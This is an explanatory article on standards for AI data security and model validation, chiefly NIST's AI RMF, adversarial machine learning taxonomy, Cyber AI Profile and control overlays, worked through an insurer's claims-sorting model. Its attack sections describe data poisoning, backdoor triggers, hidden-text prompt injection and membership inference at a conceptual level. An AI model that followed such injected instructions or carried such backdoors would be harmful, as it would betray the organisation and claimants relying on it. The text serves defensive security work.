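# Standards for securing AI data and validating models: data provenance, adversarial testing and the security extensions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

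## What is being protected, from whom, and by what kinds of document

Standards for securing AI data and validating models are documents from governments and standards bodies that describe how an organisation can protect the data and models behind an AI system and gather evidence that the system works. They cover records of where training data came from, protection against tampering, ordinary testing, and deliberate attacks on one's own system to find its weak points. Most are voluntary. In the United States, the main author is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems, is the starting point for much later security guidance.

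Machine learning needs its own documents because a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and a reviewer can read it. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the model does well on a large set of examples. Anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour without touching the code, and nobody can read the weights the way a reviewer reads code.

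### An insurer and its claims model

Suppose an insurance company wants software to sort incoming claims. It downloads an open-weight language model, one whose developer has put the weights online for anyone to copy. It buys 40,000 old claim documents from a data broker, each labeled with how a human adjuster handled the claim. It then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on this smaller dataset until it sorts claims much as those adjusters did. In daily use, the model receives each claim as text and scans and sends it either to quick payment or to a human investigator.

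An attacker has several places to start. The purchased documents came from clinics and repair garages through a broker, and anyone along the way could have added forged claims or changed a label. The downloaded weights may come from a dishonest publisher, or somebody may have swapped the file on the download site. Fine-tuning depends on code, third-party libraries and staff accounts, and a person with access to any of these can alter the result. Once the model is in service, every claimant writes part of its input. Someone who can submit many claims and watch where they go can also learn about the model from its outputs, and perhaps about the people whose claims it was trained on.

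Like any other company, the insurer also faces risks from stolen passwords and unpatched servers. These are conventional cybersecurity problems, and the AI documents mostly leave them to existing standards in that field.

### The attacks

The vocabulary for attacks that exploit the learning process comes largely from NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The report sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, knows and can control, and by when the attack happens. It gives each class a code, such as NISTAML.023 for backdoor poisoning, so that other documents can refer to it exactly. It treats predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers, separately from generative AI, which produces text or images. The insurer needs both parts because it uses a generative model for a predictive task.

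Attacks can be classified first by the attacker's goal. An attack on availability makes the system slow or useless, so that claims pile up. An attack on integrity makes it give the answer the attacker wants, such as quick payment for a false claim. An attack on privacy extracts confidential information, such as a patient's diagnosis or the model's weights. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, in which someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the model's outputs. Misuse matters less to an insurer whose model only picks one of two queues.

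Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything, including its weights and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, including the insurer's case. An attacker who guesses which open-weight model the insurer started from can download the same file, and lacks only the changes made by fine-tuning. Even keeping the whole model secret would offer limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can fool a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers can also build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and use that attack on the real target, often successfully.

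**Data poisoning** means planting or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A crude attacker flips labels at random until the model is bad at everything, which the insurer would probably notice because ordinary accuracy figures would drop. Targeted poisoning is much harder to defend against because it changes the model's answers on only a few chosen cases and leaves average accuracy unchanged. The attacker does not always need to control the labels. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker supplies examples that make the model misbehave even though somebody else labels them honestly.

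Few real cases are documented, because the attacker has to reach the training data. In the three that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to misbehave in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. On VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to get it misclassified. An insurer that retrains its model every month on incoming claims would be exposed to the same kind of attack.

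A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first published backdoor attack, in 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. In the insurer's case, the trigger might be the name of a garage that does not exist. The model would send every claim that mentions the garage to quick payment and route all other claims correctly. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data needs access to the training set and must later submit an input with the trigger, which is easy for a fraudulent claimant.

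The attacker can also leave the data alone and publish a model that already contains the backdoor, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning. Some of these backdoors survive fine-tuning by a downstream user, so the insurer could check all 40,000 documents, find none poisoned, and still have a compromised system.

An **adversarial example** is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have produced many, for instance by putting black and white stickers on a road sign so that a vision system misreads it. Text is harder to alter this way, because words can't be changed gradually and the altered sentence must keep its meaning. Real attackers seem to use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain,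 the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by mathematical optimisation. A New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of what prosecutors described as a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Doctored scans of repair invoices would be a similar kind of attack.

**Prompt injection** is text placed in a language model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the designer's instructions and the outsider's text through the same channel, with nothing that firmly separates them. A claimant could write, in white letters on a white page, that the claim has already passed investigation and should go to quick payment. This is *indirect* injection, since the attacker is a third party who controls a document the system will read. In *direct* injection,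 the attacker is the person using the model. Existing defences do not stop every technique, so Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection will sometimes succeed and limit the damage. For example, a model that can only choose a queue, and cannot send emails or issue payments, can make at most one bad choice per claim.

**Extraction** covers several ways of getting confidential information out of a model. An attacker may prompt a generative model until it repeats pieces of its training data. An attacker can also use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from, so an unusually low error on one record suggests that the record was among them. If the insurer had bought only claims for cancer treatment, confirming that a person's claim was in the training set would disclose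 their diagnosis. Model extraction targets the weights or architecture. Queries generally yield an imitation that behaves similarly rather than an exact copy, but an imitation is often enough to prepare the other attacks.

The defences against all of these attacks lack proofs of security. Cryptographers can prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used learning algorithms, so people adopt most defences because they appear to work, and new attacks regularly break them.

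The draft of a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), keeps the same arrangement. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks against agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves. Comments close on 18 December 2026. The draft uses "SI" instead of "AI". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Older publications keep their wording.

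### Where the attacks fall in a system's life

The taxonomy's basic division is between training and deployment. The AI RMF has a finer one, with six lifecycle stages, and the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies use the same six in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). The attacks fall on them roughly like this:

| Stage | What the insurer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Decides what the model may do and which data to buy | No attack yet, but these choices limit what a later prompt injection can achieve |
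| Collect and process data | Buys and cleans the 40,000 documents | Data poisoning, including the planting of a backdoor |
| Build and use model | Downloads the weights and fine-tunes them | Model poisoning; tampering with the training code |
| Verify and validate | Tests the result | A backdoor passes every test that lacks its trigger |
| Deploy and use | Connects the model to live claims | Adversarial examples, prompt injection, extraction, use of a planted trigger |
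| Operate and monitor | Watches results and retrains | The same attacks, plus fresh poisoning through new training data |

NIST places testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) in every stage, despite the name of the fourth. It also recommends that the people who verify and validate a model not be the people who built it.

### Five terms

A **hash** is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If the broker publishes the hash of its archive and somebody then edits one claim from $1,200 to $7,200, the insurer will compute a different hash from the edited archive. The comparison helps only if the published hash reached the insurer by a route the attacker did not control. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the broker published, and that file may already have been poisoned.

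A **digital signature** also identifies the signer. The broker uses a secret private key to compute a value from the archive, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact file. An impostor can compute a correct hash for a forged archive but cannot produce the broker's signature for it.

**Data provenance** is the record of where data came from, who changed it and how. The record for a single claim might show that a clinic in Leeds supplied the document in March, the broker removed the patient's name in April, and an adjuster added the label in May.

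**Verification** checks that a model meets its specification. If the specification calls for one of two labels within two seconds, the insurer can verify that in an afternoon. **Validation** means gathering evidence that the model is fit for its intended use, a definition that NIST takes from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. If the purchased documents all concern car accidents and the insurer mostly covers flood damage, the model could return a valid label on time in every case, and so pass verification, while sorting flood claims no better than chance.

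### Kinds of document

A **law** binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Laws in this field tend to be general. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't define that level. A **harmonised standard** supplies the missing detail. European standards bodies write it at the European Commission's request, and once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that it meets those requirements.

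A **management-system standard** concerns the organisation more than the product. ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. A certificate is evidence that the insurer has a process for dealing with poisoned data, but only weak evidence about whether such data has affected this particular model.

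The AI RMF is a **voluntary framework** in which NIST describes outcomes for organisations to aim for and deliberately leaves the methods to them. A **control catalogue** is more concrete. It lists controls, which are specific safeguards that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check. NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of controls for information systems in general. Organisations select and adapt controls from it rather than applying them all, and NIST publishes ready-made adaptations, called overlays, for particular kinds of system, such as industrial control equipment.

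A **technical specification** is the most exact of these documents. It specifies how something works in enough detail that engineers working separately can build products that work together. One example is FIPS 204, in which NIST defines a digital signature algorithm step by step.

A few organisations write nearly all of these documents, apart from the laws. NIST produces frameworks, control catalogues and cryptographic standards for the United States, though people use them far beyond its borders. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, publish international standards and run their AI work jointly. CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent for Europe and are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act. ETSI, a European body that grew out of telecommunications and whose members include companies, publishes standards and specifications for digital technology, including several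 on securing AI.

In an ISO, IEC or European standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the text reads "the organisation shall record the source of each dataset" and the insurer has no record for the 40,000 documents, it does not conform to the standard. If the text read "should" instead, the insurer could claim conformity without the record. Even a "shall" binds an organisation only if it has undertaken to follow the document or if a law or contract obliges it to.

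## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework treats security

The AI RMF covers every kind of risk from an AI system, from unfair decisions to energy use, and only a small part of it concerns security. It divides risk management into four functions. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, which are short statements of outcomes the organisation should achieve.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
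|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and decides who is responsible for what | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what the system is for, what goes into it and whom it could harm | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, treats the risks and responds to incidents | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single system such as the claims model. NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then Map, then Measure or Manage, but it allows any order. An organisation can also use only some of the 72 subcategories.

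The functions serve seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, one of which is "secure and resilient". The others are validity and reliability, safety, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST defines a system as secure if it can maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it can withstand unexpected events, or at least degrade safely. The claims model would be resilient if, during a wave of forged invoices, it sent all doubtful claims to human investigators instead of paying them. NIST names adversarial examples, data poisoning, and the theft of models or training data through the system's own interface as common security concerns. The 2023 text does not mention prompt injection.

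The NIST framework covers data provenance mainly under transparency and accountability, rather than security. NIST recommends keeping the provenance of training data to support both, but none of the framework's 72 subcategories mentions provenance by name. An insurer that read only the passages on security could miss the record-keeping that would help it trace a poisoned claim to its source.

In an appendix, NIST lists what earlier guidance failed to cover, including evasion (the use of adversarial examples), model extraction, membership inference, and the risks of fine-tuning a model for a new purpose. This is close to the insurer's situation, but the subcategories fill only a small part of the gap.

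### The subcategories that bear on security

**Govern 6** covers third-party software, data and other supply-chain issues, so it applies to the insurer, which got both its weights and its claim documents from outsiders. Under Govern 6.1, an organisation has policies and procedures for the risks that third parties bring. The only such risk NIST names there is infringement of intellectual property or other rights. The insurer's policy might be to buy data only from brokers who disclose which clinics and garages supplied it, or it might only require a manager to approve each purchase.

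Govern 6.2 concerns contingency plans for failures in third-party data or AI systems "deemed to be high-risk", and NIST leaves the organisation to decide which ones qualify. The insurer would plan for what to do if the broker reports that somebody tampered with the archive. It would decide who switches the model off, who sorts claims in the meantime, and which earlier version it can restore.

Under **Map 2.3**, which covers test planning, the organisation identifies and documents how it designed its experiments, collected and selected data, and carried out construct validation (checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture). Construct validation is a real problem for the insurer because the labels on the 40,000 documents show what adjusters did with each claim. If adjusters often paid small frauds because an investigation would have cost more than the claim, a model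 that matches their decisions perfectly will miss those frauds. NIST lists availability, representativeness and suitability as examples of what to consider about data, but not authenticity.

Under **Measure 2.5**, the system should be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable", and the organisation should document how far the results hold outside the conditions of development. The insurer would test the model on claims that it kept out of the training data. If those claims were all about car accidents, it would record that it has no evidence about floods. NIST also says accuracy figures should come with realistic test sets that represent expected use, but it doesn't say how accurate a model should be or how many test claims are enough. Such a test also wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because ordinary claims don't contain the trigger.

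Security has its own subcategory, **Measure 2.7**, under which the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience "as identified in the MAP function". This wording is weaker than that of the two preceding subcategories, under which the organisation has to demonstrate that the system is valid (Measure 2.5) and that it is safe, with the remaining risk within the organisation's tolerance (Measure 2.6). If an insurer's testers got 60 of 100 forged invoices past its model and the insurer recorded that result, it would have done what Measure 2.7 describes. The decision about whether to deploy the model comes later, under Manage 1.1.

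The reference to Map also ties the evaluation to the security risks the organisation has already identified. But Map has no subcategory about attackers. The closest are Map 4, on the risks of each component, and Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of each impact. A team that had never heard of backdoors could easily leave them out of Map and would then have no reason to test for them.

**Manage 3** continues the third-party work once the system is in use. Under Manage 3.1, the organisation regularly monitors risks from third-party resources, and applies and documents controls. Under Manage 3.2, it includes the pre-trained models it built on in its routine monitoring and maintenance. The insurer would watch for news that the publisher had withdrawn the weights, or that a researcher had found a backdoor in them. The insurer decides how often to check and which tests to repeat after such news.

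NIST sets no pass threshold for tests and no attack budget, meaning how much the attacker may alter, query or control. It gives no format for training data records, and no subcategory mentions hashes, digital signatures or encryption. Two insurers could therefore follow all of these subcategories and still test and document their models very differently. One might let its testers change up to five words in a claim, submit 10,000 variants and poison 1% of the fine-tuning data. It might refuse to deploy the model if more than 2% of forged claims get through, and keep a signed record for every training document. The other might ask an employee to try some forged invoices for an afternoon and write a memo.

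NIST deliberately leaves the choice of metrics and "precise threshold values" to human judgment and does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. For general security practice, it refers readers to its other frameworks, including the Cybersecurity Framework and the Secure Software Development Framework.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

A NIST profile applies the AI RMF to a particular setting or technology. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) is the profile for generative AI. It contains more than 200 suggested actions, each with a code that ties it to a subcategory. For example, MS-2.7-007 is the seventh action under Measure 2.7. The actions address twelve risks, two of which are directly relevant to the insurer: information security and "value chain and component integration",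 NIST's term for supply-chain problems.

Measure 2.7, a single sentence, expands into nine actions on information security. One of them, MS-2.7-007, calls for red-teaming, in which people play the attacker to find a system's flaws. The attacks it lists include prompt injection, adversarial examples, data poisoning, membership inference, model extraction and sponge examples, which are inputs that make a model use as much computing time or energy as possible. An insurer that worked through this action would find data poisoning on the list even if nobody on its team had heard of it.

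MS-2.7-008 reads, "Verify fine-tuning does not compromise safety and security controls." The insurer could do this by running the same attacks on the downloaded model and its own fine-tuned version, then comparing the results. This requires a copy of the original model. In another action, NIST notes that access to the untuned model helps trace where a behaviour came from.

According to NIST, three features of generative AI make supply-chain problems worse. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, are hard to train, so many organisations reuse the same few. When a system contains components from many suppliers, it is hard to tell which component caused a fault. NIST's suggested actions include writing security requirements into suppliers' contracts, testing for data poisoning and malware, and reassessing a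 third-party model after fine-tuning it. NIST also suggests keeping an inventory of AI systems that includes data provenance, such as sources, signatures and versions. The insurer could also ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a piece of software.

The insurer can apply two of the profile's actions to its claim documents, though neither includes a method. MS-2.5-005 fits more directly because it calls for verifying the provenance of both training data and test data. GV-6.1-008 seems to supply the record-keeping that the AI RMF itself lacks: "Maintain records of changes to content made by third parties", with sources, timestamps and metadata. However, the profile often uses "content provenance" to refer to generated media, and many of the actions that use the term are about telling a real photograph from a synthetic one.

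Under GV-1.3-002, the organisation also sets minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviews them before it approves deployment. This would help with the forged invoices because the insurer would have to decide beforehand whether 60 in 100 was acceptable, though it would still choose the number itself. NIST acknowledges that current testing before deployment may be inadequate, unsystematic or a poor match for real use, and that attempts to get round a model's restrictions may not systematically assess its validity or reliability.

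### Whether anyone can test an outcome list

Critics of frameworks like the AI RMF often object that nobody can test an organisation against a list of outcomes. The objection applies well to Measure 2.7. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether an afternoon spent testing a system with forged invoices counts as evaluating its security, and nothing in the AI RMF would settle the disagreement.

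*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach that is easier to check. It comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and builds on NIST's standards and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The method is to identify the threats that AI brings to a system, select security controls to match the risk, and assess those controls. An assessor can find out whether the insurer restricts who may write to the training data folder, which is much less a matter of opinion than whether its security is "evaluated".

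NIST replies that it made the framework flexible on purpose. When it began work on the AI RMF, it decided that the framework should be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and apply to any AI technology in any sector. A fixed limit on forged claims would be useless to a hospital with an X-ray classifier, and a list of attacks from January 2023 would soon have been out of date.

That is a good reason for NIST not to set the numbers, but a weaker reason for not asking organisations to set their own. NIST could have asked each one to state in advance which attacks it would test, with what budget, and what result would stop deployment. An assessor could then hold the insurer and the hospital each to its own figures. Map 1.5 covers part of this, since it has the organisation determine and document its risk tolerances, and GV-1.3-002 covers more. Neither covers the attack budget, and without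 a stated budget, a low attack success rate may only mean that the testers didn't try very hard.

NIST does not prescribe a template for organisations that want to write their own profile. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly fills this gap. Organisations use it to describe the system and its expected conditions of use, define success, and state whether the profile describes their present practice or a target. NIST has also begun to write more specific security outcomes and controls in the Cyber AI Profile and the NIST control overlays.

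There seems to be no published evidence that organisations that adopt the AI RMF have fewer security incidents. In 2023, NIST wrote that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness as part of its future work, and it encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had helped them. A proper study would be difficult because organisations may pick any of the subcategories, so "adoption" can mean very different amounts of work. Organisations that adopt the framework may also have been more careful to begin with.

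Researchers would also need good counts of incidents. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and sharing information about incidents among the areas for further work. Until organisations do these things more consistently, a low count could just mean that an organisation isn't looking for incidents.

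### The revision, the critical infrastructure profile and the change of name

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. None of these is a security topic. The clearest target is Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility.

As of December 2026, NIST has not finished revising the framework. Its online resource centre displays the notice "A revised version is in progress" above the framework's *Executive Summary*, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers version 1.0 for download. The new version number should show how much has changed, because NIST changes the first digit only for major revisions and the second for minor ones, as in 1.1. NIST also expects to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community,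 by 2028.

The revision could still affect security indirectly. In the Generative AI Profile, NIST lists several actions on training data provenance under "information integrity", the heading that also covers misinformation. The order to delete references to misinformation applies to the AI RMF, but if NIST made the same cuts in the profile, it could accidentally remove the provenance actions too.

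A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. NIST published its plan for the profile, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), on 7 April 2026 but has not yet published the profile itself. Sheh and Stanley expect operators of critical infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI in ordinary computer systems, operational technology (the systems that run physical equipment) and industrial controls. The profile is meant to point these operators to specific risk management practices. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) gives examples of such uses, including simulated copies of data centres for managing emergencies and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully under bad conditions while alerting human supervisors. NIST has invited interested people to join working sessions and comment on drafts.

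NIST's newest titles use "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which President Trump issued on 29 September 2026. The new term applies to reports, policy documents, websites and other official material that is not legislation. It covers the same technology, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. The president's science adviser is to propose a new definition for Congress to consider. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and agency documents do not change, so the AI RMF and the Generative AI Profile keep their titles.

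Despite the name, an "SI system" in a NIST document need not be more capable than any human, and the insurer's claims model counts as one. Wiley Rein warns of practical problems if federal terms diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. NIST itself currently uses both terms. Its "SI Program" web page gives a contact address for the "AI RMF Team", while the Cyber AI Profile, run by NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*. Anyone looking for current US guidance therefore has to search for both terms.

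## How NIST has added security outcomes and controls

NIST is writing documents that lead from general aims that are hard to assess, such as Measure 2.7 of the AI RMF, to specific checks that are easy to make, such as whether an insurer's program compares a model's weights with a recorded hash each time the model starts. The Cyber AI Profile lists security outcomes for organisations that use AI, and the NIST control overlays adapt existing security controls to AI systems. SP 800-218A adds practices for people who develop models. As of December 2026, only SP 800-218A is final.

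### Outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile

The profile builds on the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk in any kind of organisation. The framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover) and 106 subcategories, each a short outcome with a code. PR.DS-01, for example, is the first outcome under Data Security in the Protect function.

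In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note what AI changes in each of the framework's subcategories. They assume the organisation already has a cybersecurity programme. Where they found nothing special about AI, they write "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." They decline to define AI, so the profile can cover old rule-based expert systems as well as language models and agents.

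Each subcategory gets separate treatment in three focus areas:

- Secure is about protecting AI systems, including their supply chains, their training data and the machines they run on. The insurer's claims model belongs here.
- Defend is about using AI for cybersecurity, for instance to pick out the real threats among thousands of alerts. It would matter to the insurer if its security team bought such a tool.
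- Thwart is about resisting attackers who use AI, for instance to fake a manager's voice. An insurer with no AI at all would still need this part.

Within each focus area, a subcategory has a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Organisations should usually start with the 1s. An outcome ranked 3 may be less urgent but can still be important. Megas and colleagues describe the ranking as subjective. It reflects experts' judgement and observations in the field, so it is not evidence that safeguards ranked 1 prevent more attacks than those ranked 3. Organisations may change the order to suit their own risks.

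Three rows bear directly on the integrity of data and models:

| | PR.DS-01 | PR.DS-11 | PR.PS-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data | Create, protect, maintain and test backups | Establish and apply configuration management |
| General considerations | AI adds concerns about poisoning and leaks, but the remedies are the same as for other software, such as encryption and backups | None | Track and version hyperparameters (settings chosen for the model or its training) as strictly as the software itself |
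| Secure | Priority 1. Standard practices | Priority 2. Keep tested backups of validated models, clean training datasets and configuration files | Priority 1. Track the extra settings that AI brings to a larger system |
| Defend | Priority 1. Fast, accurate defence needs trusted data | Priority 3. Same advice as for Secure | Priority 1. Version model configurations, prompts, thresholds and guardrail rules |
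| Thwart | Priority 2. Standard practices | Priority 3. Standard practices |
| SP 800-53 controls | CA-3, CP-9, MP-8, SC-4, SC-7, SC-12, SC-13, SC-28, SC-32, SC-39, SC-43, SI-3, SI-4, SI-7 | CP-6, CP-9 | CM-1 to CM-11 |

Most rows also refer to sources outside NIST, such as MITRE's ATLAS and guides from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

The row on stored data, PR.DS-01, is weaker than its high priority suggests. Megas and colleagues write that if someone tampers with the data, "models will not train well", which is true of crude poisoning but not of a backdoor. A backdoored model trains well and misroutes only the claims that name the attacker's invented garage. Encryption and backups protect the 40,000 claim documents only from the day the insurer receives them, so if a clinic had slipped in forged claims a year earlier, the insurer would encrypt and back those up too.

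The row on backups, PR.DS-11, becomes useful once somebody has found the problem. If the insurer learns that the documents it added in May were poisoned, it can restore April's model and dataset. But it needs some reason to believe that April's data were clean, and the profile doesn't explain how to establish that.

Data in transit (PR.DS-02) is rated 3 in all three focus areas, although Megas and colleagues list the same poisoning concerns for it as for stored data. The insurer downloads both its weights and its claim documents from outsiders, so it has good reason to give this outcome a higher priority.

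Data in use (PR.DS-10) is rated 1 under Secure, with the rule of thumb that a model is generally as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach when it runs. An insurer that lets only twelve people open its medical claims should be cautious about letting the whole company query a model trained on them. Megas and colleagues note that a conventional database query returns tightly controlled fields, whereas the results are harder to control when an AI system searches by meaning.

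### What an overlay does to a control

The controls in the last row of the table come from SP 800-53. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, people who write an overlay can select controls from that catalogue, modify them, add guidance on how to apply them, and fill in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to run a scan. NIST does not require anyone to use the AI overlays.

The project has five use cases: adapting and using generative AI, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, using a single AI agent, using several agents together, and developing AI. NIST gives résumé review and credit underwriting as examples of predictive AI, and claims sorting is similar to both. Organisations can combine overlays, and the insurer would probably need both the predictive and generative overlays.

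So far, NIST has published only an outline of the predictive overlay, prepared for a workshop in January (NIST, 2026). In one of its two scenarios, a model uses sensor data to predict when equipment will fail. In the other, a model screens job applications and learns from the results of interviews and hires. The recruitment model can be poisoned in the same way as an insurer's model that retrains on incoming claims.

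NIST builds the overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks in its adversarial machine learning taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, identifies the controls it assumes organisations already have, and then tailors controls to the scenarios.

In the middle step, NIST assumes that the organisation has already put in place NIST's "moderate" baseline, a long list of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm. US federal agencies routinely work from these baselines, but a private insurer may never have done so, in which case it would lack the safeguards that the AI refinements build on. NIST has asked for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption.

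### Worked entries from the January outline

The outline has 11 worked entries. Five cover controls already in the moderate baseline, and six cover additions to it. Each entry lists the relevant lifecycle phases, the assumptions behind it, the changes to the control, and the codes of the attacks it addresses.

AC-6, least privilege, for example, limits people and programs to the access they need for their work. NIST also applies it to models and data pipelines, and suggests a separate identity for each training pipeline, live model service and monitoring agent. In the insurer's case, the fine-tuning job could read the 40,000 documents but not edit them, and the live claims service could load the weights but not overwrite them. An assessor can check both restrictions by reviewing the permissions and trying to violate them.

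Under CM-4 (impact analysis), an organisation studies a change before making it. NIST extends this to machine-learning libraries and data pipelines because a minor configuration change could significantly alter a model's behaviour. For example, an update to the library that turns scanned invoices into text might look harmless to the IT department but still change which claims go to an investigator.

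RA-5, vulnerability scanning, is the only entry in which NIST supplies a parameter value. Organisations would scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals they choose according to risk.

An insurer can satisfy Measure 2.7 just by recording its test results, even if they are poor. SA-15(1), on quality metrics, goes further. The insurer would set its own metrics, which might include benchmarks for resilience against known attacks, and NIST expects it not to deploy a model that fails them.

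SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands, is less convincing. NIST suggests checking inputs for system commands much as security tools check for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web form. A filter can look for database commands because they have a fixed grammar, but a prompt injection can be an ordinary sentence, which no list of commands would catch. The generative overlay may deal with this better, but NIST has not published a draft of it.

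In ten of the 11 entries, NIST changes only the discussion, the text that explains a control, and leaves the requirement itself unchanged. Assessors judge an organisation mainly against the requirement, so for now the outline mostly adds advice. None of the 11 entries includes NISTAML.023, the taxonomy's code for backdoor poisoning, although several include codes for other kinds of poisoning.

NIST says the list is incomplete and names 48 more controls that it may add. These include SR-4 on provenance, CA-8 on penetration testing (hiring people to break in) and SI-7 on integrity, which are among the most useful for the insurer. The outline gives only a code and a name for these controls.

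### SP 800-218A and the development of models

An organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model is also a developer, and NIST's general guidance for developers is SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework. Its practices include controlling who can change source code and reviewing code before release. A team could follow these practices and still leave its training data open to every employee, because NIST didn't write them with training data in mind.

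SP 800-218A, which NIST published in 2024, extends the framework to generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that people could also use for dangerous purposes. NIST says it identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and good practices for securing them. These practices include protecting weights and training data from unauthorised changes, and looking for signs of poisoning and tampering before training. They also include tracking the provenance of training data where it is known, and recording which data have no known provenance.

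The phrase "where they know it" means the insurer could follow the practice on provenance even if the broker refused to name the clinics and garages behind the 40,000 documents. The insurer could write "origin unknown" beside each one, and it would at least know how much of its data came from sources it couldn't identify.

NIST plans to connect these practices to SP 800-53 through the overlay for developers, so that a developer who already uses the catalogue can see which control protects which part of a model. However, it describes the work as "resources pending".

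### From Measure 2.7 to a file on a server

Suppose the insurer wants to turn Measure 2.7 into something an assessor can check, starting with the risk that somebody alters its files. The table shows which links NIST provides and which the insurer has to make itself.

| Level | What it contains | Where the link from the level above comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF Measure 2.7 | Evaluate and document security and resilience | Starting point |
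| Cybersecurity Framework PR.DS-01 | Protect stored data, including its integrity | The insurer |
| SP 800-53 control SI-7 | Detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information | NIST, for information systems in general |
| The insurer's own rule | Check the weights, claim documents, labels and training settings against recorded hashes | The insurer |
| Evidence | Records, interviews and a live test | The assessor, using NIST's general procedures |

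The first link is missing because of the revision of the AI RMF. Megas and colleagues explain in a footnote that they will include the AI RMF in a future version of the profile. The AI RMF refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework as a whole, but that gives an insurer little help in choosing among 106 subcategories. PR.DS-01 is a reasonable choice for this risk, though a different risk, such as doctored invoices, would lead to a different subcategory.

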